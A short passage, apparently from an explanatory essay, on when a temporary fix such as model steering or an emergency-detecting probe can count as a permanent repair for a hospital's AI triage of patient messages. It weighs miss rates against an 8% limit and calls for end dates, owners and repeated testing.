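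A temporary patch needs an end date and someone responsible for replacing it, because a patch that works fairly well makes the replacement seem less urgent. If the replacement is late, the hospital should decide again whether the patch is enough, taking the extra patients into account, since another year at a 10% miss rate would mean 15 more deaths or lasting injuries.

A patch can be a permanent repair when software can check every answer, as with the phone number, or when tests on realistic cases show a failure rate below the limit and staff keep repeating those tests. Steering falls far short of this standard for triage, since the best setting Basu and colleagues tried still missed 44% of the hazards. Even with the model restricted to appointment and prescription requests, a probe that missed 10% of emergencies would slightly exceed the 8% limit. The hospital could lower the probe's threshold,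 accept more false alarms and test it again on new messages.
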